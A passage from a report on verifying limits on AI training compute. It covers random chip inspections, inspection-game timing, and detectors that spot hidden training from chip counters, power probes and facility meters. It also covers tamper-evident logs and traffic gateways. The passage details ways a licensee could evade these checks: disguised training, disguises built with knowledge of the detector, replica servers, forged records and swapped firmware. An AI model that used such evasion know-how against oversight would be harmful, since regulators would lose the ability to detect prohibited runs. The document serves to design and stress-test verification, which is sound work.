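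Shavit's own table uses the same chip speed, snapshot rate and monthly checks, with 90% confidence. These are some of its rows, with the number of inspections needed per year:

| Run | FLOP | Fleet of 1,000 chips | Fleet of 100,000 | Fleet of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
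| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected model with 10 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^28 | – | – | 58 |

The dashes mark fleets too small to finish the run in a year. The number of inspections needed depends on the share of the fleet that the run occupies, so for a run of a given size, a fleet 100 times larger needs about 100 times as many inspections. Sampling therefore works well for runs near the frontier but badly for small ones. Finding a run the size of GPT-3, which needs only ten chips for a year, would mean inspecting about a quarter of the example fleet.

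### Weaker inspections, smaller runs and shared runs

In the example so far, inspectors recognise every sampled chip that holds a snapshot from the prohibited run. If they recognise only half of these chips, each draw is half as likely to detect the run, so the verifier must sample about twice as many chips. The table shows this and other changes to the example.

| Case | Chance that one draw exposes the run | Inspections a year for 90% | For 99% |
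|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, all involved chips with snapshots recognised | 3.0% | 76 | 151 |
| Same run at 40% utilisation | 7.5% | 30 | 59 |
| Inspectors recognise half of the involved chips | 1.5% | 152 | 304 |
| Inspectors recognise a tenth | 0.3% | 764 | 1,527 |
| Run of 10^25 FLOP | 0.3% | 764 | 1,527 |
| Run of 10^27 FLOP | 30% | 7 | 13 |

An inspection that misses nine out of ten involved chips would still be usable with a large enough sample, provided its misses were independent of each other. They may well be correlated, because a forged transcript that fools the verifier on one chip will probably fool it on every chip in the run. If there is a 20% chance that the licensee has a forgery that works on every chip, no sample, however large, can raise the chance of detection above 80%.

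Several owners can also share a run. If ten licensees with 100,000 chips each contribute equally to a run of 10^26 FLOP, each supplies about 317 chips. Inspecting 76 chips at just one licensee gives the verifier a 20% chance of finding the run. Inspecting 76 at each of the ten brings the chance of catching at least one licensee back to about 90%. Shavit therefore recommends treating all owners as one large fleet. This works only for owners under inspection. If nine tenths of the computing comes from unmonitored hardware, only 317 chips in the licensee's fleet took part in the run, and detecting it takes 764 inspections.

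### How many inspectors this takes

Shavit assumes one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners bring them to a central site. At that rate, checking 151 chips from the example fleet would take one inspector about eight weeks.

He also estimated the effort for the whole world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, it would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere. That would require about 232 inspectors, while the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The world now has more chips than he assumed. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips, for which the same calculation gives about 470 inspectors.

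Checking only where chips are is cheaper than checking what they did. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from an American think tank, applies the same kind of formula to a registry of exported chips. The export agency would have to inspect 229 chips to be 90% confident that no more than 10,000 out of a million had gone missing. Inspecting that many every six months means about 460 inspections a year, or one for every 2,000 chips. Owners would mail the chips to a government office, where staff would spend under ten minutes on each. CNAS puts the cost at about $11 million a year, mostly for salaries.

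In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that private auditors do the inspections. He estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a diversion within six months, at a cost of $2.5 million a year. The US export control agency currently makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled goods. It could inspect a sample of 151 chips from one licensee, but could not run a worldwide programme. Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site visits effective but so labour-intensive that the agency should reserve them for high-risk exports. A licensee that has 100,000 chips and has committed not to use them for prohibited training would presumably qualify.

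Inspectors may be a minor expense. The licensee also has to store its transcripts, including saved copies of the weights that can take up terabytes each, and someone has to pay for re-running parts of the training. Shavit expects these costs to grow in proportion to the licensee's total computing. He thinks companies would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one.

### What a clean sample shows

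Suppose the verifier inspects *n* randomly chosen chips and all of them pass. If a share *x* of the fleet would fail inspection, the chance of this result is (1 − *x*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *x* is about 3/*n*, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The verifier can then be 95% confident that the share of the fleet that would fail is less than about 3/*n*.

For 151 clean inspections, the bound is 2% of the fleet, or 2,000 chips, which could do about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at full speed. The result is good evidence against a run of 10^26 FLOP but is consistent with several runs of 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a single run of 10^25 FLOP with the same confidence, the verifier would need almost 1,000 clean inspections. The bound shrinks as the sample grows, but it doesn't reach zero until the verifier has inspected every chip.

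The probability that the licensee has complied also depends on how suspicious the verifier was before sampling, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% probability of compliance. If a sample with a 90% chance of catching a prohibited run finds nothing, a verifier that initially put the chance of such a run at 10% should lower it to about 1%. A verifier that started at 50% should lower it to about 9%.

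### Visits and a licensee that plans around them

In the sampling formula, the licensee chooses only how many chips to use. A real cheat would also consider when inspectors are likely to come. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s as the "inspection game", in which an inspector with limited resources faces an operator who may break a rule. Avenhaus and Krieger solve many versions of it in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), mostly with nuclear inspections in mind.

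In a simple version, the year begins and ends with a check that finds any violation, and the inspector has one visit in between. The operator wants to go undetected for as long as possible. If the inspector always comes in the middle of the year, the operator can start on 1 January or right after the visit and go undetected for about 183 days. If the operator has to choose its starting date without knowing when the visit will be, the inspector does best to pick a random day in the first 63% of the year, with later days somewhat more likely. The operator then goes undetected for at most 134 days on average, whatever starting date it chooses. This limit is the length of the year divided by *e*.

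| Visits during the year | Evenly spaced visits that the operator can see | Random visits that it can't foresee or observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 days | 134 days |
| 2 | 122 days | 78 days |
| 3 | 91 days | 55 days |

With many visits, random timing roughly halves the time to detection compared with even spacing, but only if the licensee commits in advance to a date for starting prohibited training. If it can decide after each visit whether to start, evenly spaced visits are the inspector's best plan. A licensee notices inspectors in its data centre, so surprise visits may not speed up detection that much. They are mainly useful for giving the licensee less time to prepare the chips.

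Snapshots come closer to the model's assumption that the licensee can't observe visits. The licensee may notice that a chip has frozen briefly, but by then the chip has recorded the hash, and the timing of one snapshot doesn't help predict the next. Snapshots also stay on the chip after the run ends, so the licensee can't avoid detection by finishing between two visits. At full speed, the whole fleet could complete 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. About two thirds of its chips would then hold a snapshot from the run, and a single round of six inspections would almost certainly find one.

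By then, though, the model would exist and the licensee could have copied it. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a paper on such games, introduces a "critical time" within which the inspector must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. For a training run, this is roughly the time until the model is useful, which could be less than two weeks or most of a year. The paper treats inspections as a deterrent if the operator expects to gain less from cheating than from complying.

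A slow run gives the verifier more time, but 76 inspections a year is only about six a month. Each monthly round has about a 17% chance of finding a run that uses 3,170 chips. For a 90% chance each month, the verifier would have to inspect 76 chips per round, or about 900 a year. That is still less than one inspector's annual workload by Shavit's estimate.

The chance of detection needed for deterrence depends on the penalty. If the verifier has a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time, the penalty only has to exceed a ninth of what the licensee would gain by getting away with it. At 30%, it has to be more than 2.3 times the gain. Losing access to future chips might deter a company, but perhaps not a government that badly wants the model.

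The verifier should also be careful with a fixed quota of visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a game by Dresher in which the inspector has a set number of visits, fewer than the number of periods, and the operator can count the visits. After the last visit, the operator can violate the rule without risk in the remaining periods. A licence that promised six visits a year would have this flaw if the sixth came in September and nobody checked the logs at the end of the year.

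Announcing the sampling rate and sticking to it can help. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that where false alarms are unavoidable, an inspector who publicly commits to a strategy can sometimes get an operator to comply when it otherwise wouldn't. The inspector would publish how many chips it samples but keep secret which ones.

### When the draw isn't random or the chip isn't real

The formula requires every chip in the fleet to have the same chance of inspection, but it is much cheaper to check 76 chips in one building than in thirty. Suppose the fleet fills thirty halls of equal size and the prohibited run occupies one of them. If the inspector picks one hall at random and draws all 76 chips there, the chance of finding the run is about 3%, compared with 90% for 76 chips drawn from the whole fleet. In Grunewald's estimate, auditors address a similar problem by visiting sites with more chips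 more often.

A licensee could also bias the draw by falsely claiming that chips had broken. CNAS estimates that about 5% of AI chips in heavy use fail each year, which would be 5,000 in the example fleet. A licensee could claim that all 3,170 chips in the run had failed and been scrapped, and the number of failures would still look normal. The verifier therefore has to count a missing chip as a failed inspection until the licensee produces the remains. The high failure rate also helps the verifier, because data centres already swap out 10 to 100 times as many chips for repairs as CNAS's inspections would require.

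The licensee might also move chips before a visit or show the inspector something else. *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British think tank BISI, describes companies passing audits with non-functional replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. An inspector who only counts servers would miss this, but one who electronically reads the serial number of a randomly chosen chip should notice, unless the licensee can also fake the chip's identity. CNAS recommends a deadline too short for an owner to bring a chip back from another country. Video inspections are cheaper, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a company could stage them, for instance with AI-generated footage.

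Finally, the traces have to exist and survive until the inspection. Shavit notes that a licensee might install the logging firmware only shortly before an inspection, so chips would have to confirm earlier, in a signed report, that they are running it. If the verifier suspects the chipmaker of helping the licensee, it also needs a way to check the firmware for hidden switches that turn off logging. The snapshot rate matters less, since the formula gives about 280 inspections with one snapshot every hundred days, compared with 76 with one every ten.

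### Chips that are not on the list

All these calculations start from a complete list of the fleet. A licensee that has sold a listed chip can't produce it when the verifier asks, so a random sample will reveal such losses if there are enough of them. Inspections can't reveal unlisted chips, because they have no chance of being drawn.

Allegations of diverted or missing chips compiled by Epoch AI total the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Courts haven't confirmed most of these cases, and the true number could be higher or lower, but about 1% of the alleged total would be enough for the run in the example.

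Exemptions have a similar effect. Shavit concedes that some chips would have to run without the logging firmware, since there is no simple way to tell training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. His guarantee covers only the chips that the licensee allows the verifier to monitor. In the example fleet, 3,200 exempt chips running at full speed could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, unless something else, such as an interconnect limit, prevented them from training together.

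A verifier that samples 151 chips can apply what it learns to the other 99,849 on the list, but it needs other evidence about chips missing from the list.

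## Laboratory tests of whether training can be recognised

Sampling works only if an inspector can tell what a chip was doing. Shavit's weight snapshots would show this, but they depend on logging firmware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log of its use. Several groups have therefore tested whether a verifier can recognise training from physical signals such as power draw, without seeing the licensee's code, data or weights.

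### Why training leaves a physical mark

Inference needs only a forward pass, which computes the model's output from its input. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and then a weight update. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-PowerTrace* that, for a typical layer, the forward pass takes one matrix multiplication and the backward pass takes two. They recorded power draw ten times a second during 1,788 training runs, all of which further trained existing models, and 405 inference runs. In training, the forward pass produces a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass produces a longer, more uneven one. In inference, power peaks while the chip processes the prompt, then stays lower while it generates the answer.

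Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update makes training stand out more than anything else does. The chip probably spends most of the update waiting for its memory, so its power draw dips briefly. In large clusters, power draw also rises and falls roughly once a second, because the chips all compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results.

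In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue that training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running inference on it, because the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. A licensee can spread this energy use over time but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates. The argument is sound, but a verifier can't apply it directly without knowing how much text the chip processed. Rahman and Tajdari also tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and found that 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training. Detectors therefore have to look at how the signals change over time.

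### Counters inside the chip

NVIDIA chips have counters that continuously measure how busy the chip is, how much memory and power it uses, its temperature, its clock speeds and its data traffic with the rest of the server. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs.

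Their detector is a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a 30-second window of readings shows training. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others (its *false-alarm rate*). When Rahman and Tajdari left one chip model out of the examples the detector learned from and then tested the detector on that model, it still classified more than 99% of undisguised work correctly.

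Disguised training was harder to recognise. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises, 20 families in all, and retrained the detector after each round.

| Disguises | Detected before the detector had seen any disguise | Detected after it had seen other disguises, but not this one |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Round 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Round 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
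| Round 4, one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Round 4, several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Round 5, designed with access to the detector | – | 43–87% |

Once the detector had seen examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. The last column, which covers disguises it had not seen, is more relevant to a licence because a licensee would try something new. The average in that column is 92%, but the lowest figure, 43%, matters more because a licensee would pick the disguise that works best.

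That lowest figure comes from disguises built with knowledge of how the detector works internally. Before retraining, such disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. A verifier should therefore keep its detector secret. It could also store the readings and recheck them with later versions of the detector, although it might then find the run only after the model was finished.

The results for several chips are encouraging, since a prohibited run needs thousands. Rahman and Tajdari explain that chips working together must exchange data in characteristic patterns, which gives the licensee more to hide. However, they used at most eight chips at once.

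### A probe on the power cable

All of these results depend on the counter readings being genuine. The licensee controls the software that reads the counters, so it could invent values or replay readings from permitted work, and no improvement to the detector would fix this. Rahman and Tajdari say that a real system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signatures on the readings, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring software.

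Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. The verifier would own the probe, and the licensee's software couldn't change the probe's readings. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 non-AI tasks. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. The probe took ten million measurements a second, but accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

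They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, labelled A to D here. The table shows how often three versions of the detector recognised the training.

| Training | Detector had seen no disguises | Had seen the other three disguises | Had seen all four, but not this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
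| C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| D | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| D, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The extra rule checks for the brief dip that the weight update causes. Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after seeing which disguise was hardest to detect, so it may work less well against a new one. It also caused some additional false alarms on recordings they hadn't used to set its threshold.

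*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the November 2026 study of signature matching, later found a more serious problem when it rebuilt two of these detectors and applied them to new recordings from the same type of chip and probe. The detector trained on examples of disguised training flagged 100% of the windows in which the chip was reading prompts, which is ordinary inference. The detector trained without those examples flagged only 2.4% of these windows but missed one run of hidden training entirely. The rebuilt detectors were somewhat less accurate than the originals on the original data, so the comparison is rough. The results still suggest that making a detector harder to fool can make it useless for some permitted work, and that the verifier may not discover this until the detector is used on that work.

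### Comparing work with the declaration

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* is mainly about the signature-matching detector described earlier, which learns only the declared work. The data are 62 runs with 23.4 hours of continuous recordings from one H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. On the test day, the detector found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

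The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was running inference for only about half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms during that half hour, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour during inference.

An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. Undeclared non-AI work kept the detector in alarm 99.8% of the time, and a training job that discarded all its weight updates triggered it as reliably as a real one. The method also needs good reference recordings. When the recordings left out prompt reading, the detector flagged all prompt reading. With recordings made from a few minutes of one day's work, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

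A verifier would therefore have to watch as every declared kind of job is recorded over several days. It should also occasionally run some real training to check that this triggers the alarm, in case the licensee has corrupted the reference data.

### One meter for a whole hall

Installing a probe on each of 100,000 chips would be a large project, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would need people on site almost continuously. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examine the cheaper option of metering a whole facility's power supply and looking for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

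In simulations, their method recognised at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They assumed that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked and tested eight ways of hiding training. Only one was very effective, and its best version hid training in 73% of windows.

These results come from a model of a data centre, and no one has yet repeated them with a meter on a real one. The researchers developed the inference part of the model themselves and haven't compared it with measurements. Data centres may also install batteries to smooth their power draw for the sake of the grid, which could erase the rhythm. The verifier would then have to put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

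A meter of this kind also can't distinguish a permitted training run from a prohibited one. The rhythm doesn't show how large a run is. Kimpson and colleagues found in their study of covert computing that total energy limits the possible size only weakly. The method suits halls where the licensee has declared that it does no training.

### Signals that need no trusted firmware

Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the chip's firmware nor the server can be trusted. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and measures how long it takes to answer. Depending on its type, the puzzle needs many parallel calculations, a long sequence of steps, or large matrix multiplications. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late. In tests on NVIDIA's T4 and H100, larger language models running on the same chip caused longer delays.

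Another test fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and queries it at unpredictable times. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room, the response takes over a third of a second longer. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model with 72 billion weights, part of the random data no longer fitted in the memory and the delay was visible.

These tests show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not that the chip is training a model. The researchers ran them only alongside inference and didn't measure rates of false alarms or missed detections. The memory test could help with chips that the licensee says are idle, because filling most of a chip's memory with the verifier's data leaves little room for a large model. It would be poorly suited to chips in normal use, which need that memory. The puzzles that run continuously also consume power and slow down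 legitimate work.

The approaches differ most in who could falsify the evidence:

| Evidence | Who controls it | Tested on | Training recognised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | The licensee, unless the hardware protects the readings | Up to 8 chips, nine models | 98.9% overall, 43–100% for unseen disguises | 3.06% of windows |
| Cable probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | The verifier | One H200 | 94–100% undisguised, 48–100% for unseen disguises | Up to 100% for one permitted task in a later test |
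| Cable probe compared with the declaration (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) | The verifier, though the licensee's chips produce the reference | One H200 | At least 99.9% of windows | One in 8.8 hours, mostly idle |
| Facility meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | The verifier | Simulation | At least 96% undisguised, 27% for the best disguise | 1% of windows |
| Timed puzzles (Monfared and colleagues) | The verifier asks, the licensee's chip answers | T4 and H100 | Not tested | Not measured |

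Using two kinds of measurement together would make forgery harder. Rahman and Tajdari compared readings from a desktop AI chip's counters with those from a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts under some of the disguises, because they kept its main processor busy. The chip's counters didn't show this increase.

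### What a 3% false-alarm rate means for a fleet

Suppose the example fleet did no training for a year, and the verifier monitored every chip with Rahman and Tajdari's detector. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, it would flag about 1.1 million of the 36.5 million chip-days, more than a third of the chip-days needed for a prohibited run of 10^26 FLOP. With 30-second windows, the same rate would produce 88 false alarms per chip per day, or 8.8 million a day for the fleet, far too many to investigate one by one. The detector in the November study seems to raise far fewer false alarms, but one every 8.8 hours per chip would still be about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips.

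The licensee could argue that 1.1 million flagged chip-days aren't enough for a prohibited run, which is reasonable if the detector recognises nearly all training. But if it recognises only 43% of some disguised training, the fleet could have spent 2.6 million chip-days on training, about nine tenths of what a 10^26 FLOP run needs. The detector's output alone therefore only just supports the claim at 10^26 FLOP, and doesn't support it at 10^25.

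An alarm would also be less reliable in a fleet that does little training than it is in the laboratory. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97% of the flagged windows contained training, but more than 60% of the runs were training runs. If a prohibited run took up 8% of the fleet's time over a year and the rest was inference, only about 74% of the flagged time would be training. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the share would be about 21%.

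### Following up a sample of the alarms

The verifier can thoroughly check a random sample of the flagged chip-days instead of investigating every alarm. It could compare them with the licensee's declaration, re-run part of the declared job or look at weight snapshots if they exist. The table shows how many checks it would need for a 99% chance of finding the run. The numbers are for checks that always give the right answer and, except in the last row, a fleet that does no permitted training.

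| Case | Share of flagged time that belongs to the run | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, undisguised | 74% | 4 |
| 10^26 FLOP, detector recognises 43% | 55% | 6 |
| 10^26 FLOP, and the detector always flags a permitted job that fills a fifth of the fleet's year | 26% | 16 |
| 10^25 FLOP, undisguised | 21% | 21 |
| 10^25 FLOP, detector recognises 43% | 10% | 44 |
| 10^26 FLOP, and permitted training fills half the fleet's year | 13% | 33 |

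Without a detector, the verifier would have to check 56 randomly chosen chip-days to find the run of 10^26 FLOP, and 579 to find the smaller run. So even a detector with many false alarms can make inspections roughly ten times as efficient if the fleet mostly does inference. It helps much less in a fleet that does a lot of permitted training, because it flags all of that training too.

The third row allows for *correlated errors*. A detector with a 3% error rate may judge most jobs perfectly and misjudge one job every time, as happened with prompt reading. If that job is common in the fleet, the false-alarm rate could be far above 3%. The verifier can learn to recognise the job after a few checks, but must then make sure that the licensee doesn't use the exception to hide training.

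Misses are worse when they are correlated, because a disguise that works on one chip will probably work on all of them, and then none of the flagged time will come from the prohibited run. The verifier should therefore also check some chips that the detector has not flagged. If it checks 56 chip-days chosen at random, regardless of what the detector flags, it keeps its 99% chance of finding a run of 10^26 FLOP even if the detector fails completely.

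### Watching for longer

Repeated observation would solve most of these problems if errors were independent. Suppose the detector flags 43% of the windows of disguised training and 3.06% of other windows. An hour contains 120 windows, so the detector would flag about 51 on a chip doing disguised training and about 4 on any other chip. If the verifier investigated only chips with at least 20 flagged windows in an hour, it would have less than one false alarm a year in the whole fleet and would miss almost no disguised training.

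Kimpson and colleagues tested in their simulations how far this works when errors are not independent. They compared each five-minute window with 5,000 windows without training and calculated *p*, roughly the share of those windows that looked at least as much like training. Each window then received a score:

> evidence = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

A suspicious window with *p* = 0.01 scores 5, and an unremarkable one with *p* = 0.5 scores about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the scores as they come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. If the windows without training are independent, this keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.1% however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without training, the method raised three false alarms.

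Against the best disguise, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Detection depended on each run's rhythm, which stayed the same all day, so the windows were not independent. If each window had had an independent 27% chance of detection, almost every run would have been caught within a day. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence didn't build up at all, so watching for longer wouldn't have helped.

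False alarms would at least be manageable. If the fleet filled thirty halls, each with one meter, a verifier who restarted the test every day could expect about 11 false alarms a year. A real hall might produce more, because some permitted work also has a steady rhythm. Wang and colleagues observed regular cycles in inference when the chips handled a constant number of requests, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that processing large batches of text may look like training.

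### What hiding costs the licensee

Disguising training slows it down, which helps with compute accounting because the run needs more chip-days. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% on the models for which they report it. At those speeds, a run that normally takes 2.9 million chip-days would take between 4.0 and 9.4 million, or 11–26% of the chip-days available to the example fleet in a year.

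With the best disguise in the simulated data centre, a model learned less from each piece of text, although the chips didn't slow down. Kimpson and colleagues needed 93% more computing to train a small model to the same quality with this disguise, and 267% more with a less effective version.

A licensee that wanted to hide a 10^26 FLOP run would therefore have to explain away a much larger part of the fleet's time. But these slowdowns were measured in brief tests on single chips, in one case with a model of only 30 million weights. Neither study rules out a disguise that slows training less, and a licensee with a year to prepare could try many more disguises than the researchers did.

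### Production fleets and reinforcement learning

The experiments on real hardware used one to eight chips, whereas a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 7,900. Training could be easier to recognise at larger scale. Kimpson and colleagues report that the training rhythm changed the power draw of a single A100 by only about 0.4%, because most of the swing in power during training comes from many chips pausing together.

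Other differences favour the licensee. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test inference for many users at once, which is what a commercial fleet mostly does. They also tested only disguises written in standard AI software, while a capable licensee could write its own low-level code. None of the measurements covered Google's or Huawei's chips.

Reinforcement learning poses a more basic problem, because much of the work is inference. The model generates a large number of answers, the developer's software scores them, and the chips then adjust the weights. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the larger reasoning model, generating answers accounted for 87% of the energy in the final stages of training, which were mostly reinforcement learning. The paper describes generating answers in this way as functionally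 identical to large-scale inference.

The two tasks ran on separate chips. The chips generating answers drew about 600 watts each, while those adjusting the weights drew only 130–220 watts because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for answers. A detector that measures one chip at a time would probably classify the answer-generating chips as inference. That label would be accurate for what those chips were doing, but they would still be part of a training run, and their operations would count towards the limit.

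The share of time spent generating answers varies between systems. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured it at 49–58% for a model with 32 billion weights. At that share, even a detector that recognised weight updates perfectly would detect only about half of the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge.

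None of the recognition experiments included ordinary reinforcement learning, so nobody knows how their detectors would classify it. A verifier might find the chips that update the weights and then work out which others supply them with answers. The chips that generate the answers must regularly receive the new weights, so network traffic could reveal the connection. Otherwise, the verifier would have to check whether the answers went to customers, as the licensee declared, or back into training.

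## Can records be shown to be complete?

To find out whether a chip's answers went to customers or back into training, the verifier needs records of what entered and left the chip, and the licensee keeps those records. A signature can prove that a record is genuine, but it can't prove that the licensee handed over every record or that the chips recorded every job.

In a demonstration of *Fides*, an open-source program that simulates a monitored chip, the chip runs a training step during work it declares as inference. A verifier that checks a random sample of the recorded events has about a 46% chance of detecting the step in any one reporting period, and in one run it did so in the third period. When the verifier required a cryptographic proof that the record contained no forbidden event, it detected the violation in all 20 trials. But the simulation always records the training step, and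 a real chip that left it out of the record would pass both checks.

### Making a missing entry visible

A log can be designed to reveal omissions in five steps:

1. The chip signs each entry with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. Nobody without the key can forge or alter an entry, but the licensee can still delete one.
2. The chip numbers its entries with a counter that can only go up. If entry 5,018 follows entry 5,016, one is missing. The counter has to survive resets, because otherwise the licensee could return the chip to an earlier state and write a different entry 5,017.
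3. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. The latest hash then fixes the whole history, since a change to any earlier entry would change every hash after it.
4. The chip sends its latest hash to the verifier at regular intervals, and the verifier notes the time. Without this step, the licensee could cut off the end of the log and claim that the chip had been off since September. At 32 bytes per chip per hour, the example fleet would send less than 80 megabytes a day.
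5. When the chip starts, built-in code checks the firmware and refuses to run any version that doesn't log every job.

Signatures, counters, hashes and timestamps protect entries the chip has written. Only the start-up check addresses work the chip never logged. If the licensee can load other firmware, it can train for a month, restart the approved version and resume the log at the next entry number. The numbering would then have no gap, and the month without entries would look the same as a month without power. An electricity meter outside the chip could distinguish the two cases.

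The licensee might also invent entries to account for time the chips spent on something else. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a hash-chained log of every training step. An auditor signs the last hash before revealing which steps it will check, so the developer can't adjust the record to suit the audit. They warn that a developer that produces all the records itself could still make up a consistent history of computations that never happened, so their design adds an outside check, a device that records the traffic between servers.

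### What current chips can certify

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes two functions that already exist. Platform attestation lets a processor, AI chip or network chip prove that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing builds on this to create a sealed area inside an AI chip, and lets outsiders verify which code runs there. A licensee could use these functions to give the verifier *workload certificates*, signed statements that a particular chip ran a particular program.

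Such certificates would be good evidence for permitted work. But a chip produces no certificate when it is idle or runs a job outside the sealed area, so the verifier can learn very little from a missing certificate. A missing certificate would be more informative if the chip blocked all uncertified work. Current chips offer signatures and a check of their own software, but not the permanent, numbered log that completeness requires. Even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, as noted in the discussion of laboratory tests.

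The security of these functions is also disputed. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking outsourced training, treats hardware attestation as important but incomplete, because recent research found that AI jobs in trusted hardware can still be attacked through the chip's inner workings or the host computer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that concluded that no single technique for checking chip design and manufacturing gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could hide malicious circuits in a supplier's component, subtly alter the material of the transistors or swap the silicon inside the package, and no later update could fix this.

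New chips built for verification might do better, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect them to take six to ten years from specification to deployment. They also see reliance on a handful of manufacturers as a problem for international agreements. Under an export licence, that problem falls mostly on the licensee, since the verifier may well be the chipmaker's own government. The verifier has more reason to worry about what the licensee does to the chips after delivery. If a state's engineers might be helping the licensee, the verifier shouldn't rely only on certificates from the chips.

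### Recording what leaves the data centre

The verifier could instead record what passes through the cables. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that all traffic between a data centre and the outside world has to cross. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published the design in April 2026. It works roughly like this:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that both sides generate together. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
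2. The gateway calculates hashes of the contents and sends them to the verifier, and both sides note the time.
3. The licensee stores the contents.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes. The licensee has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work without showing the data to the verifier.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because the design gives each side a copy of what the other's device sends. It does this with passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre without electronics. The licensee can check that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can check that the licensee hasn't changed them.

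Storing the records is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a licensee with 100,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Packaging the answers more efficiently could reduce the amount of data by several orders of magnitude.

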